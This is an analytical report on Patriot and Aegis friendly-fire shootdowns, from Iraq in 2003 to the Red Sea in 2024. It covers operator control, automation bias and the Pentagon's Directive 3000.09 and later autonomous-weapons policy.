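The Defense Science Board task force judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success." It counted eight of the nine engagements as confirmed successes and the ninth as a probable one. The Iraqi missiles of 2003 were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. However, their short range and the fear of chemical warheads still made them difficult targets.

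The task force warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. One of the three shortfalls it identified was Mode IV IFF, which "performed very poorly." Training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the task force remained "puzzled" that nobody had mustered enough support to fix it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes an explanation from Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former testing director, who said the Pentagon did not consider IFF as important a purchase as large, highly visible weapons programs. The task force wanted Mode IV fixed and aircraft given additional protection, such as safe corridors for their return.

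Another shortfall was in shared situational awareness, meaning a common and accurate picture of what was in the air. The task force found that Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and AWACS radar planes lacked the necessary communication links and the ability to match tracks. Planners had tended to assume that these systems exchanged data routinely and agreed on which track was which. A battery could be "very much alone," connected mainly to its own battalion headquarters, and sometimes only weakly. One of the task force's briefings concerned a ban on moving data in and out of the theater and limits in Pentagon regulations on matching tracks, which suggests that rules as well as equipment kept the systems from sharing data.

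Better information sharing would have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado, who had almost no outside information. But in the F/A-18 case, sharing among Patriot units made them more confident in a mistake. A link to an AWACS plane or an Aegis ship, with different radars and software, would have been more useful than another report from a Patriot battery.

The last shortfall was Patriot's operating protocol, which was "largely automatic," with operators who "were trained to trust the system's software." The task force accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. In Iraq, however, there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 friendly flights, a ratio the task force put at 4,000 to one (it is about 4,600 to one). It recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also advised the Army to keep Patriot in good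 condition during the move to MEADS, which would take until about 2015.

### One flight in 20,500, two engagements in 11

The figures from the war support two very different statements about Patriot's safety. For each aircraft it shot down, coalition pilots made:

41,000 ÷ 2 = 20,500 flights.

American Patriot units also fought 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft:

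2 ÷ 11 = about 18 percent.

Hawley gives 18 percent as the "unacceptable" rate that led Vane to ask for help. This is the share of Patriot's firings in which the target was friendly, whereas the earlier figure is the share of flights that ended in a shootdown. Both figures are based on the same two shootdowns.

They differ so much because there were many friendly flights and few enemy missiles. Let *F* be the number of friendly flights and *e* the chance that Patriot fires on any one of them. Let *M* be the number of enemy missiles and *d* the chance that Patriot fires on each. The share of engagements that are mistakes is:

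*eF* ÷ (*eF* + *dM*).

In Iraq, *eF* was 2 and *dM* was 9. Only the traffic varies in the table. The error rate is fixed at one in 20,500 flights, and Patriot is assumed to engage every missile.

| Friendly flights | Enemy missiles | Friendly aircraft shot down, on average | Share of engagements that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 41,000 | 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 41,000 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
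| 4,100 | 9 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 410,000 | 9 | 20 | 69% |

The same equipment and crews could thus look excellent in a heavy missile attack and terrible in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. To bring the share of mistakes down to 1 percent in Iraq, Patriot would have had to fire on only one friendly flight in 451,000, a rate 22 times lower than its actual one. The Defense Science Board similarly estimated that, with about 60 fire units deployed, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that even a very small chance of error at each observation could lead to a shootdown.

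Two shootdowns are too few to estimate either rate precisely. If the errors were independent, a standard 95 percent interval for the rate per flight runs from about one shootdown in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700. For the share of engagements, it runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

The 18 percent also combines two types of target. Patriot crews engaged ten targets as ballistic missiles, of which nine were Iraqi missiles and one was the F/A-18. They engaged only one target as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. A single case is weak evidence of the long-run error rate, but it is consistent with the RAF investigators' complaint that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad.

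False alarms were probably more common than false engagements, because crews did not fire on everything the computer labeled a missile. Riggs's sources described 15 false missiles on Echo Battery's screens on April 3 and another that turned out to be the second F/A-18. Adding the two shootdowns gives 18 false alarms. Iraq fired at least 23 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. Even if all of them had set off alarms, 18 of 41 alarms, or 44 percent, would have been false. The estimate is rough and depends on the accounts of unnamed soldiers, but it suggests why crews needed a way to check a label before acting on it.

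### Whether more operator control would have worked

The Defense Science Board's summary recommends more operator control without saying what the operators should do with it or how long they would need. Hawley quotes two slightly more specific sentences from the full report, which recommend that Patriot move toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises." Hawley himself adds that soldiers who uncritically accept the computer's recommendation are not exercising effective control.

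If the Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado, as the official accounts indicate, a person was already in the loop. With another approval step, the same people would have judged the same symbol. They needed a reason to doubt it and enough time to act on that doubt.

The RAF investigators said the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says it had less than ten seconds. Hawley had read the Army's secret reports, so his figure deserves some weight, but he mentions it only in passing, as an example of how quickly crews must respond to ballistic missiles, and the computer had not labeled the Tornado as one. The two figures might also measure different intervals, such as the time from the first symbol and the time from the failed IFF query. The RAF figure is probably the better guide to the whole episode. A trained crew with a minute could have checked the track's flight data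 and waited to see whether its path changed, but with ten seconds it could have done little more than accept or refuse the label.

The F/A-18 incident is better evidence that a check could work, because Alpha Battery's officers held their fire after looking at the other jet's flight data, although they had more time than Echo's crew.

Real ballistic missiles give crews less time. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command reported that crews had to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 within roughly 90 seconds, and it recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of batteries. By Bertuccelli's estimates, detection takes 20 seconds and preparing the launch takes another 20, which would leave about 50 seconds to check the target. That is enough time for one track, but if three arrived together, the crew would have under 17 seconds for each.

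Operators with more control would also sometimes reject a real missile. Suppose the crews of 2003 had caught both mistakes and saved the three airmen, but had wrongly refused a share *m* of the nine Iraqi missiles, each of which would have killed *k* people. Their extra control would have saved lives overall only if:

9*mk* < 3.

If each missile had killed 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did, the highest acceptable rate of crews wrongly refusing to fire at real missiles would have been 1.2 percent. If each had killed one person, it would have been 33 percent. Dhahran was an exceptionally bad case, so the true limit was probably between those figures, but tired soldiers with under a minute to decide might still have been unable to stay within it.

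The argument for operator control is much stronger for anti-radiation missiles than for ballistic ones, because wrongly refusing to fire on an anti-radiation missile usually does less harm. When the American F-16 hit a Patriot radar with a HARM during the war, nobody was injured. Crews could have had orders to check any supposed anti-radiation missile before firing, while still firing quickly on ballistic missiles. The narrower software criteria that the RAF investigators wanted would have prevented some false labels without taking any of the crew's time.

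The Army had tried more operator control before. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, computers directed the batteries' responses early in the 1991 air war, and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. After false targets appeared, units changed their procedures so that operators decided whether to fire. By 2003 the usual protocol was largely automatic again. Keeping operators in control may be harder still in the wars the task force expected, in which batteries would have to fight aircraft and missiles at the same time.

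### Crews, trainers and designers

None of the published findings recommended punishing the soldiers who fired, but officials disagreed about how much the crews' performance mattered. Vane told Hawley's team that the operators had shown a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation." The Army's board of inquiry placed more of the responsibility on those who had trained them. It criticized "rote drills" that took the place of judgment and considered Patriot "too lethal" for soldiers with so little training.

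Hawley names "undisciplined automation" as the first cause. He uses the term to mean that designers automated functions, and users adopted them, without regard for the operators. He traces the crews' trust to earlier decisions by engineers, trainers and commanders, and warns against blaming the operators or their battle staff too much.

Hawley also criticizes his own profession. Human-factors specialists had discussed the Vincennes shootdown widely after 1988, and Patriot's operation had much in common with that of other systems that had failed. Yet when he reviewed some 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot, he found no mention of the Vincennes. The Army's specialists had missed what he calls "the elephants in the middle of the room": operators were losing the ability to supervise the system effectively, and they needed more expertise to do it.

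Coyle blamed the design and the orders. In the Los Angeles Times, he asked, "Why were the Patriots even shooting at aircraft?", since almost anything flying over Iraq was American or British. He argued that if Patriot could not tell an aircraft from a missile, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. This is reasonable, but a rule against firing on aircraft would not have been enough, because the crews already had no anti-aircraft role and fired at what they believed were missiles. A useful rule would have had to restrict fire on targets labeled as missiles, which would have risked letting a real one through.

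Hawley's explanation has the most evidence, because his team read the investigators' files and interviewed people in the branch. It explains less well why crews with similar training behaved differently. Alpha's officers questioned the computer on April 2 and Echo's did not, so the training did not make every crew accept every label.

### A systems-safety analysis of the Tornado loss

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) took a different approach to fault, using a method developed by McCarthy's adviser at MIT, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Leveson argues that conventional inquiries trace a chain of failures backward and tend to stop when they find an operator to blame. Her model treats an accident as a failure of control. Each person or organization in a system has to enforce limits on what happens below it, and acts on a belief about the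 current situation. Accidents often happen when that belief is wrong, even if every part of the system works as designed.

McCarthy applied this to seven parts of the organization: the Patriot crew, the Tornado crew, the Patriot battalion, the RAF wing at the airfield, the separate land and air commands, and the headquarters above both. For each he asked what it should have prevented, what it did and what it believed. The Tornado crew believed their IFF was working. The Patriot crew believed Mode IV was enough to identify a friendly aircraft. The battalion may have believed the same, which would explain why it let an isolated battery operate without Mode I codes. All of them relied on a single transponder, which had stopped replying without anyone noticing.

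This approach produced some points that the published British summary lacks. McCarthy argued that the battalion could have sent narrower missile criteria over the improvised radio link, and the crew could have typed them in by hand. The same link would have been too slow to check a target in the minute before launch. He also asked why no controller had noticed the Tornado's silence during a whole combat mission, and recommended a check each time a new authority took over an aircraft. He pointed out that a ground crew won't discover they have loaded the wrong codes into a transponder if they test it with those same codes.

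McCarthy worked from the published British and American summaries and interviewed nobody involved, so his account of what the headquarters believed is partly guesswork. His method also identifies faults at every level but does not rank them, so he gives a long list of recommendations without indicating which would have mattered most.

One way to rank the fixes is by how much of the crew's one minute they would have used. Commanders could have narrowed the missile criteria, loaded the missing codes, tested the transponder in flight and moved the return route hours or days before the Tornado came home, without using any of that minute. McCarthy also recommended training crews to classify targets themselves and override the computer, which they would have had to do within the minute.

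## Retraining Patriot crews and writing rules on human control, 2005 to 2026

The US Army accepted part of this criticism. In 2017, Hawley thought the Army's most important change after the 2003 shootdowns was accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to check how the computer had classified a track. A crew that checks the evidence behind a missile symbol may notice, for example, that the object is flying no faster than an airplane.

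### What the Army changed and what it left alone

Most of the new training was added to existing courses. Hawley found that neither the courses nor the units' own exercises had become much longer, and that both fell short of what research on expertise suggests a job this complex requires. Specialists had recommended new methods, but the Army had not adopted them. It also kept moving soldiers to other posts before they had enough practice at managing an air battle. Inexperience had already been a problem in 2003. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, quoted by Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

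Bode and Watts also describe an attempt at deeper reform. The Army assigned specialists at its research laboratory to secure human control over Patriot, partly through a series of training tests. The tests did not go as planned, many known problems recurred, and Patriot training as a whole did not change significantly.

The Pentagon testing office's report for fiscal year 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, covers five flight tests, all against targets that stood in for missiles. Three succeeded. In one of the failures, the battery fired a third interceptor because of a false indication that a launch had failed, and all three interceptors missed. The office saw a gap in the Army's testing and recommended one or two more simulators that could confront a battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. It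 also recommended tests during joint exercises with many types of aircraft. Either would have come closer to the conditions of 2003 than firing-range tests with one or two targets.

Hawley lists no redesign of the crews' displays. Software upgrades continued, but incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested the upgrades, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for. Hawley gives no figures, so it is unclear whether such incidents had become less common.

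The strictest safeguard was the requirement that the Air Force, rather than Patriot crews, authorize every Patriot shot. The requirement had applied since the F/A-18 was lost and was still in force in 2017.

### Why idle monitors take over badly

The Army based its reforms on the assumption that a better-prepared crew could catch the computer's mistakes. Hawley doubted that anyone could do this reliably after hours of only watching. Major General Vane had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" when he asked the Army Research Laboratory for help in 2004.

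The figures from the 2003 war give an idea of how rarely a crew had to act. Up to 40 American batteries took part, and they fought 11 engagements in 30 days. If every battery had operated around the clock, the average time between engagements for a single battery would have been:

40 × 30 × 24 ÷ 11 = about 2,600 hours, or 109 days.

A crew that worked one eight-hour shift a day would have waited almost a year. This is a rough average, because batteries moved and shut down and missiles did not arrive evenly.

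Operators of an automated system have less to do but more to watch, because the system has more components whose status they must monitor. Staying alert when nothing unusual happens is tiring, and a long period without errors encourages operators to skip checks. When something unusual appears, they have to notice it, work out what the computer has done, rebuild a picture of the surrounding traffic and decide whether to intervene. An operator running the engagement by hand would already know most of this. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who have only been monitoring detect abnormal events later and take longer to respond correctly. They also lose skills they seldom use, as pilots do when they rely too heavily on automated flight controls.

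Bode and Watts add that operators may not know how the computer reaches its decisions, so they are second-guessing a process they do not understand. Hawley concluded that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He used design researcher Donald Norman's phrase "dangerous middle ground" to describe automation that still needs people to intervene at critical moments but makes it hard for them to do so well.

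This argument only partly fits the 2003 shootdowns. Echo Battery's crew was on high alert, not bored, and the crew that fired on the Tornado noticed the track but had few means of checking it. Alpha Battery's officers intervened competently when they held their fire on the second F/A-18. They knew which figures to check and had a reason to check them. Their success strengthens Hawley's case for training and suggests that monitoring is less hopeless than he feared, at least when a crew has some time.

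### The training Hawley wanted

Hawley thought crews should learn through experience when to trust Patriot and when to examine a track more closely. They would need long, hands-on training on difficult cases and detailed knowledge of how the control software works. A crew trained mainly in drills, as Patriot crews were before 2003, can be as "brittle" as the software, because both fail when a situation does not match a familiar pattern.

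Hawley also wanted air defense units to behave more like high-reliability organizations, a term used by the organizational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. Their examples include air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people stay wary and look for small errors before they grow. Hawley did not think Patriot units met that standard. Several high-reliability organizations had to create their own subcultures, which often put them at odds with the larger bodies they belonged to. A Patriot unit that tried to keep its best operators in the control station for years would similarly have clashed with the Army's normal personnel rotation.

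Hawley acknowledged that better training has limits. The emergencies that most require an operator are also the hardest to reproduce in a simulator, as the false missiles in Kuwait had been. Hawley wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system.

Hawley therefore wanted designers to involve operators earlier. The Pentagon usually sets detailed requirements at the start, then develops, tests and fields a system. Most serious evaluation comes near the end, when there is rarely money or time for a redesign. But specialists often cannot tell whether people will work well with an automated function until they watch skilled operators use a prototype. He saw the same sequence in the programs for Patriot's successors.

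A survey experiment offers some support for his emphasis on knowledge. The Navy's TADMUS researchers had not reported whether officers would follow a computer's wrong threat ratings. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the broader question of when people trust an AI's identification. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with decision aids described as either human or AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, overconfidence, and whether the aid was described as highly competent also affected the results.

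The pattern suggests that a short introduction to an automated system could lead operators to trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public, not air defense crews, and nobody would die if they were wrong. General knowledge of AI also differs from knowing how a particular radar system misclassifies an airplane as a missile. The experiment is better evidence about who tends to trust a machine than about how much training would have saved the aircraft lost in 2003.

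### From "positive human control" to Directive 3000.09

In 1987, before the shootdowns, Congress barred federal agencies from funding certain missile defenses unless they could fire only "by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." Bode and Watts treat this law as binding on Patriot, but the wording that Hawley reproduces covers only strategic defenses against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, while the rocket is burning or shortly afterward. Patriot intercepts short-range missiles near the end of their flight, so the law probably did not apply to it. This may help explain why Hawley saw so little effect from the requirement for "positive human control."

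The Pentagon adopted a broader policy on November 21, 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive set guidelines to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements," a term that includes shootdowns like those of 2003. Scharre, then an official in the defense secretary's office, had a leading role in developing the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that, contrary to common belief, the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop," a phrase that did not appear in the department's policy.

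Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version on January 25, 2023. The new version ran to 24 pages, up from 15, and added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior approval, a working group to advise on reviews, and a set of ethical principles for AI. According to Breaking Defense (2023), these additions made the review process clearer without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons.

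The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. This flexibility lets one policy cover both a ship's close-in gun and a drone that searches for tanks. It also means a crew with ten seconds to veto a shot might satisfy the rule if officials decide the threat leaves no alternative.

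Other requirements are more specific, and several address problems that arose in 2003:

- Displays must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform. On Hawley's account, confusion about this led to the launch that killed the F/A-18's pilot.
- The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must periodically review whether operators understand the system's limits, which many Patriot users before 2003 did not.
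- Tests must be realistic, and later software changes need further testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features.

The directive also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." Under this definition, operators are explicitly not required to achieve the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything. Officials therefore have to weigh aircraft shot down by mistake against attacks that get through, but the directive gives no formula or number for what is acceptable.

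### Operator-supervised weapons and saturation attacks

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The computer may find, identify and rank possible targets beforehand. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. It is classed as operator-supervised if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

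| Category | Operator's part | Closest Patriot equivalent | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific group | An operator presses "engage" for each target | Not required if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop an engagement | Automatic mode with a crew at the consoles | Required, with exceptions for some defensive uses |
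| Autonomous without supervision | None after activation | None in normal use | Required, except for some non-lethal weapons |

A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes falls under the rules for autonomous weapons, so Patriot would too, even though its crew can approve shots one by one. A crew also can't make automatic fire semi-autonomous by authorizing shots at "any ballistic missile," because the directive states that a general class of targets is not a specific group.

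The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, from "time-critical or saturation attacks." The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, such as missiles and other equipment. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for human judgment, displays, testing and training.

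Patriot's defense of an air base against Scuds would fit this exemption well. The case is less clear for batteries that protect troops in the field, as in both 2003 shootdowns, because the directive refers to installations and crewed platforms. Either way, the exemption depends on how officials intend to use the weapon. In 2003, crews intended to fire at missiles but killed three airmen because Patriot had mislabeled their aircraft as missiles. An official could have concluded that Patriot was a supervised defense against urgent missile attacks without considering how often it made this mistake.

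The exemption also does not depend on how many friendly aircraft are nearby. A close-in gun that fires at fast objects low over the open sea is unlikely to encounter much friendly traffic, whereas Patriot in 2003 operated among thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. Both defend against urgent attacks, but the risk of a mistaken shootdown is much greater for Patriot. The directive requires testing under realistic conditions, which could reveal this difference, but only if the tests include enough friendly aircraft.

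Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for not covering the CIA, which has taken part in armed drone operations. It called for transparent reviews and limits on the deputy secretary of defense's power to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need." Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic also wanted binding national law and a treaty, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

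### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Campaigners at the United Nations proposed a different test, "meaningful human control," a term the British organization Article 36 introduced in 2013. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva the following year. Many participants assumed that existing air defenses already met this standard because crews supervise them and limit where and when they operate.

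Bode and Watts dispute this. They call human control "meaningless" in many cases because operators lack the time and information to deliberate about a target. The Russian S-400, for instance, can respond in nine or ten seconds, and short-range systems such as Goalkeeper are faster. They also apply the word to a gradual change in which each software update automated another task and people came to accept a smaller human role. At least 89 militaries operate air defense systems, and in Bode and Watts's view, the daily practice of these militaries created an unspoken norm about what is appropriate before diplomats could agree on a rule. A treaty that described current practice as meaningful control would make that low standard permanent.

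"Meaning-less Human Control" (2021) proposes that an operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. It calls for international law to prohibit weapons that make this impossible. The isolated crew that fired on the Tornado in 2003 fell short of these conditions.

The evidence for a worldwide norm is weaker than the evidence about Patriot. Bode and Watts acknowledge that a system's advertised features do not show how crews use it. An unspoken norm is also hard to test, because a government may stay silent because it accepts the norm, is unaware of it or wants to keep its methods secret. The United States also tightened authority over Patriot shots after 2003, but Bode and Watts count such changes as tactical adjustments that did not lead militaries to reconsider automation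 itself.

Bode and Watts's other cases do not all support the same conclusion. They describe the Vincennes as an example of too little trust in a machine, although they write, apparently by mistake, that its instruments showed the airliner descending. On January 8, 2020, an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had told its air defenses to expect cruise missiles. The crew could not reach their commanders and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because its software was unlikely to mistake an airliner for a cruise missile.

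If so, people made the wrong identification and automatic classification might have prevented it, which weakens the idea that automation is the common cause. A human decision still does not guarantee control, since a crew with ten seconds and no link to headquarters could not deliberate much either.

### Defending against more missiles than people can handle

Supporters of automatic defense have a strong argument against requiring a person to deliberate about every target. In a saturation attack, as even Hawley accepted, operators who check every target can fall behind, and people may die because of the delay, possibly including the crew.

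Bode and Watts answer that militaries partly create the need for speed themselves, because they automate to gain time and then find that people cannot keep up with the machines. This is true of software updates that shorten an engagement more than the threat requires, but not of an enemy missile's flight time, which the defenders cannot control. A treaty that required deliberation about each target might make close-in guns useless against the attacks they were built to stop.

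A person can still exercise control before the attack by deciding when to turn on automatic fire, in which area and against what kinds of track. Bode and Watts think such limits are not enough by themselves, and the 2003 shootdowns support their view. Commanders had given Patriot the narrow task of defending against missiles, but the computer's criteria for classifying a track as a missile were broad enough to include aircraft. Limits set in advance protect friendly aircraft only if these criteria are narrow and someone has tested them against ordinary air traffic.

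### American policy in 2026

Some of what Bode and Watts had called an unspoken norm began to appear in official writing in 2026. In April the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how its forces choose targets, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as having a "human in the loop" and foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. It also suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems," while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Directive 3000.09 did not require this, though it may have been American practice at the time. The doctrine covers targeting in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how air defense crews will work.

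Two months before that, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had fallen out over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other matters, Just Security reports. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and by early October a federal appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline carried with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The directive permits such weapons if they pass review, so it could not have resolved an argument about whether they should exist.

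In June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline passed in September, and no new version had publicly appeared by early December. The 2023 text was probably still in force, though the Pentagon may have revised it without an announcement, as it did when it approved the targeting doctrine. Just Security urged the Pentagon to clarify the existing definitions, including how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group." It also noted that some weapons can operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because commanders require a person to approve each attack. Patriot crews can add or remove that requirement by switching modes.

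Officials made other decisions that autumn to increase speed. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the services' drone programs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans for the command to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission covers building and using unmanned systems, not supervising air defenses.

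A memorandum Hegseth signed on September 28 bears more directly on air defense. In it, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information, and services may not repeat another service's safety review unless a significant change creates a new risk. If early tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the remaining paperwork continues. The rules for firing remain unchanged. The memorandum's effect on friendly aircraft will depend partly on whether the early tests include such aircraft, as the Pentagon's testing office recommended for Patriot in 2005.

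## The aircraft shot down by USS Gettysburg in 2024 and over Kuwait in 2026

Early on December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at American fighters returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected in time. The other narrowly missed a second Super Hornet. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation almost a year later. In March 2026 the United States also lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and the cause remains uncertain.

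### The night in the Red Sea

The Truman and its escorts had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking merchant ships. A German warship there had already fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake in February 2024, according to Business Insider, and the missiles failed to reach it only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The Gettysburg was the strike group's air and missile defense commander, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), so its crew was responsible for protecting every ship in the group. But the cruiser had been operating elsewhere and had rejoined the carrier only a few days earlier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew took no part in planning the group's first attack on Houthi targets, which the Truman's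 jets carried out that night.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the events from the 152-page investigation. The jets took off at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time on December 21. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to help defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he called his superiors to object. The air wing's air defense briefing had not reached all the units involved.

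The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch took over in the Gettysburg's combat information center while the jets were returning. The ship was also recovering its helicopter, which required it to reduce its SPY-1 radar coverage until shortly before the shooting. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they expected anything still in the air to be hostile.

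The Gettysburg fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on December 21, when it was already December 22 in the Red Sea. The jet it destroyed was serving as a tanker and was on approach to the carrier. The jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned toward them.

### What the identification aids showed

The crew had several ways to recognize a friendly jet, but most were unreliable that night, according to findings reported by TWZ and Marine Corps Times.

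| Aid | What it should provide | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode now in use | Intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies and Mode 5 replies missing from the display |
| Link 16, a radio data link | The position and identity that a friendly aircraft reports about itself | Down from about 6 to 9 p.m., after repeated failures in earlier days |
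| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a sensor network | One track built from the radars of several ships and aircraft | IFF replies did not match up with its tracks |
| SPY-1 radar | The aircraft's position and movement | Reduced coverage during the helicopter landing |
| E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | A separate view of the same airspace | Radar problems |

Link 16 came back more than two hours before the shooting, so the evening's outage alone cannot explain why the crew did not recognize the jets. But investigators also listed, among the ship's deficiencies, a problem with the self-reported positions sent over Link 16.

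The new watch did not know that IFF was failing, and this changed what a missing reply meant. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a track has a 10 percent chance of being a missile before anyone interrogates it, and that missiles never reply. If IFF works well and only 2 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer, silence raises the chance that the track is a missile to:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = about 85 percent.

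If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, the chance after the same silence is much lower:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = about 18 percent.

If the watch had known about the fault, it would have had good reason to look for other evidence. The failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command, so the officers who might have warned the watch or sent the ship for repairs did not have complete information either.

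The Gettysburg therefore had two of the weaknesses that the Defense Science Board named in its 2005 report on Patriot, poor IFF and poor sharing of tracks. Admiral Fogarty found in 1988 that Aegis had worked as designed on the Vincennes, whereas Navy officials acknowledged in 2025 that the Gettysburg's IFF trouble came partly from Aegis software and affected other ships. A senior officer told TWZ that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown to correct such faults.

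Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, made more specific claims about the software before the Navy released its findings. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he wrote that Link 16 self-reports, Mode 5 replies, and identifications based on an aircraft's radar emissions tended to get stuck in the ship's command and decision computers. He said the Navy's engineers had delivered the program with these faults and had not told the crew.

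According to Eyer, the missile system automatically interrogates a target before launch and blocks the launch if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If the reply reaches the antenna but stalls in the computers, the system treats a friendly aircraft as one that did not reply and allows the shot. Eyer relied on unnamed sources. The released official findings support him on the general trouble with IFF and Link 16 but do not confirm his account of how the software failed.

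### Who called the jets missiles

The crew fired because they mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The published findings do not state whether a person or a program classified the jets as missiles.

The evidence points more toward the crew. The Washington Times reports that the jets appeared on the operators' screens as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. If so, the system had failed to identify them as American but had not yet classified them as missiles. Somebody could then have concluded that an unknown contact approaching the ships was another missile, because there were no IFF replies, there had been attacks earlier that night, and all friendly aircraft were believed to have landed.

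An automated rule could also have applied the label, but the Navy has not disclosed which rules were active on the Gettysburg. The investigators attributed the decision to fire to the captain, and no published account describes the ship as firing by itself.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) and AP both report that investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Marine Corps Times quotes a finding about the "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew could have relied too much on the equipment by assuming it would show them any friendly aircraft in the area. The criticism does not necessarily mean that a computer identified the jets as missiles and the crew agreed.

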